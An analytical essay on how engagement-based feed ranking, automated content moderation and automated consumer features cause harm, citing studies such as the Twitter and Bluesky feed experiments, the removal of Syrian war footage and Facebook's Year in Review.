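People can only react to posts they see, so the reactions a ranker learns from depend partly on which posts it showed them earlier. Suppose 1,000 people see a sober news report and an inflammatory one, in random order. The sober report gets 300 clicks and 10 shares, and the inflammatory one gets 200 clicks and 40 shares. If clicks and shares count one point each, the sober report leads by 310 to 240. If a share counts five points instead, the inflammatory report leads by 400 to 350.

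The ranker now shows the inflammatory report first to another 1,000 people, because it is in the lead, and only half of them scroll far enough to see the sober one. The inflammatory report gains 400 more points and the sober one only 175, so the lead grows from 50 points to 275. The second group produces 575 points in total, compared with 550 if the sober report had come first, so the feed has improved by the ranker's own measure. Waddell & Reed's selling algorithm similarly met its 9% target while its own sales inflated the volume it was measuring.

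The economists Fabrizio Germano and Francesco Sobbrio and the computer scientist Vicenç Gómez analysed this kind of feedback in *Crowding Out the Truth?* (2022). In their model, giving more weight to likes and shares or personalising content more can increase engagement, but also misinformation and polarisation. They found evidence for some of the model's predictions in Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which put more weight on such reactions.

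### Do people want what they react to?

A company might reply that people get what they want, since nobody forces them to click. Economists call such choices *revealed preferences*, as opposed to *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a user with two conflicting kinds of preference. Roughly, an impulsive part of the user decides whether to keep scrolling, while a reflective part judges whether the time was well spent. The platform observes only the scrolling. One person may spend an hour on it because every post was worth reading and another because she couldn't stop, and both leave the same record. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform aims only to make its users better off, but it can still fail because it can't work out how to do so from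 engagement data alone.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this conflict exists on Twitter. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each user. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, as a *chronological feed* would have shown. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, which were presented in mixed order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which made it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

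The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
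| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Readers wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. That preference is fairly good evidence against the company's reply, at least for politics, because Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

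The ranked tweets made readers a little happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the audit doesn't show that the ranker made people miserable. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured their feelings immediately after each tweet, so it can't show whether the effects lasted.

If rankers fail because they lack information about what people want on reflection, one remedy is to ask them. Milli and colleagues asked each person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each of roughly 20, then reordered the tweets by the answers. The new top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, which suggests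 that people objected to hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side.

Earlier work by Amanda Agan and colleagues had suggested the opposite. As Milli and colleagues describe it, ranking by engagement on Facebook showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be more deliberate than their preference for their own racial or religious group. They also note that half of their small pool of tweets came from the engagement ranker, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from political opponents. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

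A ranker could have perfect information about what each reader wants and still not account for how that reader's feed affects everyone else. For example, a reader who enjoys hearing that the other party is evil may be entirely satisfied with a feed full of posts calling it evil.

### A feed built by researchers

Outside researchers can't usually change a platform's ranking algorithm, so they have trouble separating its effects from everything else the company does. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used this feature for an experiment published in *Nature*. According to the university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks surrounding the 2024 US election.

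One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, a second was chronological, and a third reduced the influence of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People using the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to political opponents, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts.

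Users of the third feed saw less toxic content than users of the engagement feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. Which feed participants used didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left and the engagement feed only imitated commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over to X or Facebook. But the researchers wrote the ranker themselves, so ranking by engagement was enough to produce the result without any hidden adjustment by a company.

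A less hostile feed can also mislead people about what is normal. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a preprint with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform, engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content. A "bridging" feed, which favours posts that appeal across political divides, showed less of this content but led people to underestimate how normal some of it was.

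Rankers can have political effects without using political information. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reanalysed the Milli data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) and found that Twitter's ranker increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of others. The difference disappeared once they accounted for verification status, how agitating an account's posts were and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to or retweeted the account. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. These are correlations, but they suggest that the ranker could favour one side simply because that side's accounts did more of what the ranker rewarded.

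### Does it change what people think?

Seeing angrier posts may not make people angrier. In the largest early experiments, academics worked with Meta to change what some Facebook and Instagram users saw around the 2020 US election. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one considerably changed the political content users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In other experiments in the series, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources had no effect on polarisation either.

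One objection is that the ranked feed used as the comparison probably contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that Facebook reduced misinformation in the feed after the election by making a series of temporary emergency changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found another possible reason for the null results. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment could test switching the ranker on separately from switching it off.

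Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on a combined index of views on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among the 3,759 people who started with the ranked feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. This second group was about three times as large as the first, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a comparable effect.

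Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranker led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If that is why attitudes didn't move back, the 2020 experiments may have removed the ranker too late to detect its effects. It also means that an owner can't fully undo them by turning the ranker off. But people who choose a chronological feed are unusual, and X has changed its ranker since 2023. Neither switching the ranker on nor switching it off affected party allegiance or *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other.

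In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce affective polarisation by giving rankers some of the missing information. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Four of their five rankers used software to check posts for features such as compassion, insults or appeal to both parties, and promoted or replaced them accordingly. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

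Together, the five rankers reduced the polarisation index by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of two rankers that brought in posts from outside their usual sources. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

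These benefits are small for so much extra information. The full effect might be larger, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what authors chose to write. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that social media would be harmless if rankers took account of a post's tone.

### Ignorance or choice?

There are two common explanations for why platforms rank this way. One is that their rankers lack information about wellbeing and social effects. The other is that the companies knew about the harm and chose engagement anyway. The formula shows why it is so hard to tell which is right. Suppose a platform could also predict h, the probability that a reader would, on reflection, rather not have seen a post. The new score would be

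score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … − ch,

where c is the importance the company gives to regret. For the two posts in the earlier example, using the 2023 weights, let h be 2% for the post that gets likes and 20% for the one that gets replies.

| Weight on regret (c) | Post that gets likes | Post that gets replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1175 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.0975 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.0775 | 0.02 |

The order changes only if c is above about 1.7. When c is zero, the prediction is available but has no effect. A company that has never measured regret therefore produces the same feed as one that has measured it and doesn't care, so no audit of the feed can distinguish between them.

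None of the reactions the ranker predicts measures wellbeing or relations between groups, so it has no information about its effects on them. The case that the companies also didn't know about these effects is stronger than critics often acknowledge. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences. Social effects are even harder to observe because they don't appear in any one user's record, and independent studies with thousands of participants have found small and sometimes conflicting results.

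The experiment by Stray and colleagues also gives some direct evidence that X didn't know of a way to increase engagement. Their rankers reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. A company that wanted only engagement would have had reason to adopt such a ranker if it had known the effect. The gain is small, though, and one of the five rankers significantly reduced time on X.

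Facebook's emergency measures are evidence for the other explanation. The company was evidently able to reduce misinformation when it wanted to, so it could identify at least some of it, but it made the changes only temporarily. It might have had a good reason to end them, such as too many legitimate posts losing their audience, but it must have known that a different ranking was possible. Facebook use fell under the alternative rankers, which suggests that the company also had a commercial reason to prefer the old one.

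Twitter also had evidence of political effects. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a 2022 study of about two million users, conducted by Twitter staff and academics, which found that the ranker amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. This doesn't establish that anyone was harmed, but Twitter could no longer assume that ranking by engagement was politically neutral.

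A company can also choose to remain ignorant. Narayanan reports that, under Musk, Twitter fired its algorithmic transparency team and nearly closed the data service that outside researchers relied on. If X's managers now know little about how its ranker affects people, they are partly responsible. Boeing similarly had a commercial reason to avoid closer scrutiny of MCAS.

The best evidence for telling the two explanations apart would be dated internal records of what each test of a new ranking measured, who saw the results and what they decided. If managers saw a credible estimate of harm and kept the old weights because engagement would otherwise have fallen, they chose engagement over reducing the harm. Ignorance would be the better explanation if nobody had measured the harm and the company changed its weights soon after someone did. Records of several such decisions would show roughly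 how much engagement a company was willing to give up to reduce a given harm, which would be an estimate of c.

Outsiders can run a weaker test by publishing a ranking that reduces harm without reducing engagement and seeing whether a company adopts it. If the company does, the problem was probably partly that it didn't know such a ranking was possible. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since managers might reasonably doubt that a result from desktop browsers applies to phones, or worry about the worse experiences some users reported.

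## Why does automated enforcement remove permitted material?

Social media companies use programs to remove posts that break their rules. These programs can delete a post before anyone sees it, and some can close the author's account. They also remove many posts that the rules allow, partly because whether a post is allowed can depend on facts that aren't in the post.

### Matching and classifying

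Some of these programs look for copies of files that a person has already judged. The company converts a forbidden file into a *hash*, a string of data that identifies the file, and stores the hash in a bank. When someone uploads a file, the program computes its hash and checks whether that hash is in the bank. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps separate banks for separate rules. It can set each bank to delete matches, cover them with a warning or ignore them, according to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's rulings on posts.

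A matching program detects only whether two files are the same, so it treats identical copies of a terrorist video the same way whether a recruiter or a journalist posts them. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) explains why matching works better for child sexual abuse images than for terrorist material. Most countries ban possessing the abuse images for any purpose, so a company can remove a known one without examining its context. The program's model of the world is adequate for that job but too narrow for terrorist videos, because whether one is allowed depends on how someone is using it.

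A *classifier* learns from labelled examples and scores how likely a new file is to break a rule, even if nobody has seen that file before. The company sets a threshold, and the program removes any file that scores higher or sends it to a reviewer. A company might train a classifier for extremism on a large number of Islamic State videos, as Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues (2019) describe in *Caught in the Net*. But an activist who films the group's crimes to expose them may produce footage that looks very similar.

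### Inside and outside the post

Some context is in the post itself, such as its caption, its language or an ironic tone, and a better program can recover it by examining the post more closely. Other context is outside the post, including who uploaded it, why, and what other people will use it for. Juniper Downs, YouTube's director of public policy, told The Intercept for *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* that the same clip of a terrorist attack may be news when a journalist uploads it and glorification when someone else does.

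In October 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a permitted post because a classifier missed context in the post itself. A user in Brazil had posted a picture for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign, with eight photographs of symptoms. Five showed uncovered nipples, which the rules generally banned but expressly allowed for breast cancer awareness. The classifier detected the nudity but not the words "breast cancer", which were in the picture in Portuguese, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. The company restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended and the Board had taken up the case.

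The Board recommended better detection of text in images. That wouldn't resolve every case, since anyone can add the same words to pornography, but here the file contained all the information needed to classify it correctly.

*A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a New York Times article, describes the case of a San Francisco father it calls Mark. In February 2021 his son's penis was swollen, and a nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment. Google's software flagged them as child abuse. The photographs were new, so no bank of known abuse images could have contained them, and a classifier must have picked them out. A closer look at the photographs would not have helped Mark, because they did not show that a nurse had asked for them.

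Google disabled Mark's account, and the police investigated him. He lost nearly a decade of contacts, emails and photographs, along with his phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. The digital-rights group EFF adds that Google employees looked through his whole photo collection and still upheld the decision. The picture was innocent because a nurse had requested it, but the picture alone could not show that.

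The San Francisco police quickly cleared Mark, and the Houston police cleared another father in a similar case. Mark sent Google the police finding that there had been no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. Missing context explains why the software flagged him, but not this refusal, because Google had the police finding by then.

### The Syrian war footage

Syrian activists began posting videos of protests and attacks in 2011, and YouTube came to hold most of the footage of the war. In June 2017 the company announced that it would rely more on software to find extremist videos. Syrian material soon began to disappear. Hadi al-Khatib, a founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, reviewed around 900 groups and individuals and told The New Arab that about 180 channels had closed since June. (The Intercept reported 900 closures, probably by confusing the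 number reviewed with the number closed.)

YouTube's rules allowed graphic videos with news or documentary value, and many of the closed channels belonged to groups that recorded abuses. These groups included the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and the Violations Documentation Center. Airwars, which monitors air strikes, lost at least ten videos, some of which had been online for three years without trouble. At least one contained nothing graphic, according to CNN's *YouTube and Syria*.

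Investigators were already using such footage in court. In Sweden, the former rebel Haisam Omar Sakhanh claimed that the prisoners he had helped to kill had been sentenced to death after a long trial. According to The Intercept, the prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, used YouTube videos of the preceding battle and Facebook posts to show that the executions took place no more than 48 hours after the attack was announced. The court sentenced Sakhanh to life in prison, but Attorps might well have lost the case without the videos.

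The Syrian Archive measures the losses by checking which of the videos it has copied are still online.

| What the archive counted | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of rights violations no longer on YouTube | May 2019 | At least 206,077 |
| Copied YouTube videos no longer online | June 2020 | 361,061 of 1,748,358 (21%) |
| Items that companies restored with its parent organisation's help | 2020 | 650,357 |

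Al Jaloud and colleagues report that the missing videos in the 2019 count included 381 of air strikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. The 21% includes videos that users deleted themselves and leaves out any that YouTube removed before the archive could copy them, so it is not an error rate for YouTube's software. The restorations are stronger evidence of mistakes, because the companies probably would not have restored so many items if their rules had clearly prohibited them.

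Some of the material is probably gone for good. Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen journalist, had filled a YouTube page with footage before the Islamic State executed him at 21. Rudaw's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) reports that YouTube's software erased the page three years later, and that it could not be restored because he was dead. Al Jaloud and colleagues describe the same obstacle when the uploader is in jail or has lost access to email.

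Investigators cannot request a video they don't know exists. One European officer told Human Rights Watch that deleted posts usually leave traces, because other people mention them, but that a video blocked at upload may leave none.

CNN reported in 2017 that people still reviewed almost every flagged post before YouTube removed it, so the removals can't be blamed simply on a lack of human review. The software's formal authority was mostly limited to flagging. None of the reports describes how much time reviewers had or whether they looked at the rest of a channel. A reviewer who saw only a clip of an execution would have had little more context than the classifier.

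In March 2020, when the pandemic kept reviewers at home, YouTube began letting its software remove some videos without human review. The company later acknowledged that it was removing more content that might not break its rules.

YouTube could have obtained some of the missing context. The Violations Documentation Center's name and its years of similar uploads would have suggested that the channel was not recruiting for the Islamic State. But nobody in 2017 could have listed the clips that a prosecutor would need five years later, so more context could not have protected all the evidence.

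Keeping a copy of everything removed would protect the evidence without requiring that prediction. Human Rights Watch proposes an independent archive, closed to the general public, where investigators could apply to see removed material. This would limit the software's authority by making its removals easier to reverse. But Kayyali (2022), in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, warns that indiscriminate preservation could create a store of personal information that governments could misuse. Not everyone who needs the footage wants it to be public, either. Attorps told The Intercept that the removals worried him as a prosecutor but slightly relieved him as a citizen, since extremists use such images as propaganda.

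### One wrong entry in a bank

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest showing three officers beating a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's matching system deleted it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of prohibited images relating to criminal organisations, even though two reviewers normally had to agree on each entry. The system then removed identical copies across the platform.

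Of the users whose copies it removed, 215 appealed and 210 won. The number of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta removed it only after the Oversight Board took up the case. Meta would not let the Board publish the total number of removals.

Ignorance of context explains little of the original mistake, because people had looked at the cartoon and misjudged it. It better explains why the mistake lasted. Other reviewers found 210 times that the cartoon was allowed, but the image bank was not updated. Knight Capital had a similar problem when one of its systems recorded that orders had been filled but did not send that information to the router.

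The Board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals immediately trigger a review of the entry. Meta replied, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it was testing a tool that uses appeals to find such errors. Meta could also suspend an entry automatically once, say, 20 people had appealed and most had won. This rule would not require any information about Colombia or cartoons. It would be riskier for a bank of child abuse images, where even a short suspension could do serious harm.

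When companies share a hash database, an error in it can spread to more platforms. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database of terrorist material in 2016, and it held over 300,000 hashes by July 2020. Human Rights Watch thinks small companies probably delete matches automatically because they can't afford to review each one.

### Why an accurate filter makes so many mistakes

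When few videos break the rules, a filter that classifies almost every video correctly can still flag more permitted videos than prohibited ones. Suppose 1,000 videos in a million break the rules, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 950 videos and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted ones, so only about 9% of the videos it flags break the rules.

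The company can raise the threshold, but then it misses more. The second row of the table uses invented figures for a stricter setting.

| Violations caught | Permitted videos flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Violations missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 9% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 600 | 100 | 400 | 86% |

To catch 950 violations and still have 90% of its flags correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one permitted video in 9,500. A rate of one violation in a thousand is realistic for some rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08%.

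An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of video. Suppose that 2,000 of the million videos document a war, and the filter removes half of them but makes no other mistakes. It would still leave 99.9% of permitted videos alone.

### The case for removing posts anyway

Platforms have good reasons to use automation despite these errors. YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, or about 67,000 a day, and software had flagged 93% of them. Spending five minutes reviewing each removal would take about 700 people working eight hours every day, which a company of Google's size could afford. But with a filter like the one in the first row of the table, reviewers would also have to clear more than ten wrong flags for every correct one, and YouTube would need about 8,000 of them.

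Governments have also pushed companies to act faster than people easily can. In 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, demanded that they remove extremist material within two hours. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a one-hour limit in December 2020. An earlier proposal would have allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue, according to CJR's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes* (2019). A company that faces a large fine for leaving a post up, and none for wrongly deleting one, has a reason to delete when in doubt.

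Failing to remove material can also do terrible harm. In 2017, Myanmar's security forces used Facebook to spread incitement against the Rohingya minority, more than 740,000 of whom fled the country. An expert told Human Rights Watch that Facebook had too few Burmese-speaking moderators and that its software could not read a common Burmese font. These gaps in knowledge led Facebook to leave up material it should have removed. The Oversight Board accepts that automation is essential for finding violations, and that child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent may need to be removed automatically before they do irreparable damage.

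A simple calculation shows when deleting is worth the risk. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, M the harm of leaving a violation up and W the harm of removing a permitted post. Removal does less expected harm if pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which means that

p > W / (M + W).

If a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a wrong removal, a company should remove any post with more than a 10% chance of breaking the rules. Among posts just above that threshold, about nine removals in ten will be mistakes, but removing those posts will still be justified. A high error rate therefore doesn't prove that the company lacks information or has made a bad choice.

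But W varies with context too. Deleting the only recording of a massacre is much worse than deleting one of a thousand copies of a football clip, and a system with a single threshold treats the two as equal. Companies can reduce W by keeping copies and offering fast appeals, without having to identify which recordings are important.

### What happened when Meta cut back

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would use automated scanning less and focus it on severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. By August, Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%.

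A company can make fewer mistakes without getting better at judging posts. If it used to remove 400 posts, 40 of them wrongly, and now removes 100, 10 of them wrongly, its mistakes have fallen by 75%, but one in ten removals is still wrong. The people whose posts stay up would benefit, but only because the company uses the software less.

Meta first published its worldwide *precision*, the share of removals that are correct, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which reported over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. In between, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta has published no worldwide figure from before January 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much the new policy improved precision.

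Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. But it counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Together, that is over 570,000 a day.

Most kinds of violation were about as prevalent after the change as before, which suggests that much of the earlier scanning had done little good. But in the third quarter of 2025, nudity and violent content rose on both platforms and bullying rose on Facebook, although Meta attributed this largely to changes in how reviewers labelled its samples. In the first half of 2026, violent content rose again, which Meta attributed to world events, while nudity fell on Facebook after the company began using language models to find it. These figures come from Meta, which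 changed several things at once, so they support the cutback but don't prove it was harmless.

The precision figures also depend on what Meta's reviewers can find out. According to the company's *Precision* (2025), people review a sample of removed posts and label each one as a violation or not, with a third person settling any disagreement between two reviewers. This can catch a classifier that missed a caption, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake about context outside the post, because all three reviewers may lack the same fact. If they had checked Mark's photographs without knowing about the nurse, they might well have recorded the removal as correct.

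## Why do automated products hurt people nobody meant to hurt?

YouTube's filters removed videos that people wanted to keep, while other programs show people things they very much don't want to see. On 24 December 2014, Facebook showed Eric Meyer, a web developer in Ohio, a photograph of his daughter Rebecca, who had died of brain cancer that June, aged six. Party decorations framed the photograph, which appeared under the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!"

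### The most popular photo of the year

The picture was an advertisement for Year in Review, a feature that gathered each user's most popular photos from the past year into a collection to edit and share. Meyer had chosen not to make one. Facebook put the preview in his feed anyway and kept showing it again with different festive backgrounds.

Meyer (2014), in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, didn't think anyone had meant to hurt him. He called the preview the result of "code that works in the overwhelming majority of cases", since most people's popular photos show things like parties and holidays. The designers had pictured a happy user and thought too little about people whose year had been bad.

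*Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (Shalby, 2014) explains that Year in Review chose photos by engagement. It used the number of reactions as a proxy for a happy memory, much as platforms use predicted reactions as a proxy for value when they rank a feed. The proxy probably works for everyday snapshots, because friends like a good beach photo more than a dull one. But the photos with the most reactions come from the biggest events in a person's life, and friends respond to a death at least as strongly as to a wedding. Meyer pointed out that a program can't easily distinguish a hilarious photo with many likes from a heartbreaking one.

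Suppose that 2 users in 100 lost someone during the year and posted a memorial photo, which drew more reactions than anything else they posted. A program that shows each user their most popular photo then works for the other 98 users but shows both bereaved users the memorial photo. If they each posted 100 photos, choosing by reaction count is worse for them than choosing at random, which would show the memorial photo only 1% of the time.

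Many readers blamed young, privileged programmers who had never suffered. Meyer rejected this and apologised to the Facebook team for the attention his essay had brought them. In *Well, That Escalated Quickly* (2014), he described a similar mistake by ThinkUp, a service that reported on people's social network use. It had cheerfully congratulated him on his most popular link, which led to Rebecca's obituary. Meyer knew ThinkUp's founders and considered them two of the most caring people he had met, so a lack of empathy was a poor explanation.

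### Slogans that nobody read

In 2013, shoppers found T-shirts on Amazon's British site with slogans such as "Keep Calm and Hit Her" and "Keep Calm and Knife Her". The seller, Solid Gold Bomb, had generated the slogans with a program. In a statement reprinted in Junkee's *These ‘Keep Calm And Hit Her’ T-Shirts Aren’t Going Over Well*, its founder, Michael Fowler, said he had cut a list of 202,000 words to about 1,100, then to just over 700 that suited the design. The program combined these words with endings such as "on", "off", "him" and "her".

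Someone had to read the whole slogans, because a list of acceptable words would not have shown that "hit" is harmless before "on" and threatening before "her". Fowler's figure of millions of combinations included styles, colours and sizes. If there were 16 endings, as his statement suggests, 700 words would make about 11,200 slogans. At three seconds each, one person could have read them all in a little over nine hours, and the 700 ending in "her" in 35 minutes.

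Reviewing designs looks like a waste of money to a print-on-demand business. Popular Science's *“Keep Calm And Rape,” Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* explains that nobody prints such a shirt until a customer orders it, so a seller can list thousands of designs and profit from the few that sell. Solid Gold Bomb therefore got no feedback on the designs that didn't sell. Fowler said he would have withdrawn the shirts if any had sold, and that they had been online for a year without the company noticing the problem. According to the Washington Examiner, customers started complaining on a Friday, and by Saturday afternoon the shirts and the company's 8,425 other items were gone from the site.

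Junkee doubted Fowler's account. It asked why there were no matching shirts about hitting or killing "him", and how "rape" had stayed on the word list when it was cut to 1,100 words. If a person picked the violent slogans, the program's lack of information about their meaning doesn't explain them. If nobody did, Fowler had let a program with no information about what its words meant publish them without anyone reading them first.

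### A pregnancy that didn't end in a birth

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, was 32 weeks pregnant in late 2018 when her son died. Advertisers had plenty of evidence of the pregnancy. She had used hashtags such as #30weekspregnant, clicked on maternity-wear advertisements and entered her due date in an Amazon gift registry. The advertisements for baby products continued despite evidence of the loss. According to GeekWire, she had searched for "baby not moving?", gone silent for three days and then posted that she was heartbroken, using the word "stillborn".

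Brockell told the platforms she didn't want to see their ads. In an open letter quoted in CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies when baby ads continued*, she wrote that the algorithm inferred from this that she had given birth, and sent her ads for nursing bras and strollers. She couldn't see what the software had inferred, and her due date alone might have prompted some of these ads. But her guess is plausible, because a woman who suddenly loses interest in maternity clothes has usually had her baby.

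In an earlier case, a company had the information but didn't pass it on. Privacy International's *Pregnancy persists on the internet despite miscarriage in real life* summarises the experience of Amy Pittman, who recorded her miscarriage in a pregnancy-tracking app. The developer had already sold her details to marketers and didn't tell them about the miscarriage. A few weeks before her original due date, she received a box of baby formula and a note of congratulations. The marketers' information was out of date, like the old plan that Amazon's software applied to its address records.

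*Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* (Golpayegani, 2021) describes how advertising systems can recognise a pregnancy very early but fail to adapt when it ends, even when a woman searches for information about pregnancy loss or joins a support group. The reason is probably commercial as well as technical, since new parents buy a lot and a company earns little by detecting that a pregnancy has ended. Marketplace's *The algorithm knows you have a baby, and it will exploit that* (2026) reports that advertisers still use personal data to target expectant mothers.

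### A poll about a death

In October 2023, Microsoft's news site republished a Guardian article about Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach who had died in Sydney. Microsoft's software added a poll beside the article asking readers to vote on whether the cause of her death was murder, accident or suicide. Ars Technica's *Inserted AI-generated Microsoft poll about woman’s death rankles The Guardian* (2023) reports that angry readers attacked the journalists by name, although they had nothing to do with the poll.

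The software could hardly have offered those three answers without some representation of the death, so missing facts are a poor explanation for the failure. Nothing in the software made that information a reason not to run a poll. An editor would have seen the reason without any further details about the case.

Microsoft also had earlier warnings. In the previous three months, the same platform had published an AI-generated article calling a dead basketball player "useless at 42" and had recommended a food bank to tourists in Ottawa. After the poll, the company turned off generated polls on all news articles. It told reporters that a poll "should not have appeared alongside an article of this nature", according to Mezha. This also removed polls about football results, but it didn't depend on software to identify sensitive stories.

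### Four ways to avoid the harm

Meyer proposed that Facebook show no picture until it knew the user wanted one. It could ask a yes-or-no question and let anyone who declined choose to be asked again later or never. This works equally well for a death, a divorce or a lost job, because the program doesn't have to identify what went wrong. Asking gives the program the one fact it lacks and removes its authority to act before the user answers.

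Facebook's design staff invited Meyer to talk to them in the spring of 2015. In *A “Year in Review” Review* (2015), he praised that year's edition as much more respectful and careful, though less dynamic. That is one person's judgement, but it shows that the company could change the product without abandoning it.

Consent protects only the people a company asks. Lilie James's family could not opt out of a poll on other people's screens. A suppression list, which blocks certain words or topics, is more useful against this kind of harm. A rule against polls on stories about deaths, or against violent verbs before "her", requires no personal data. But somebody has to think of each entry, and often nobody does until after an accident.

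User controls usually come too late as well. Year in Review had a menu for hiding the picture, but Meyer thought few people knew about it. A commenter on his essay said that the app crashed whenever he tried to hide a photo of his dead parents, and that the photo was back when he reopened it. In 2018, Facebook let users hide ads on only three topics (alcohol, pets and parenting), according to The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018). Facebook's head of advertising told Brockell that the setting "still needs improvement".

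Even a control that works can't make someone unsee a picture. Stephen Hackett, whose son had brain cancer, would tell his phone to stop showing him photos from before the diagnosis. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, he wrote that each picture could stay in his mind for hours or days.

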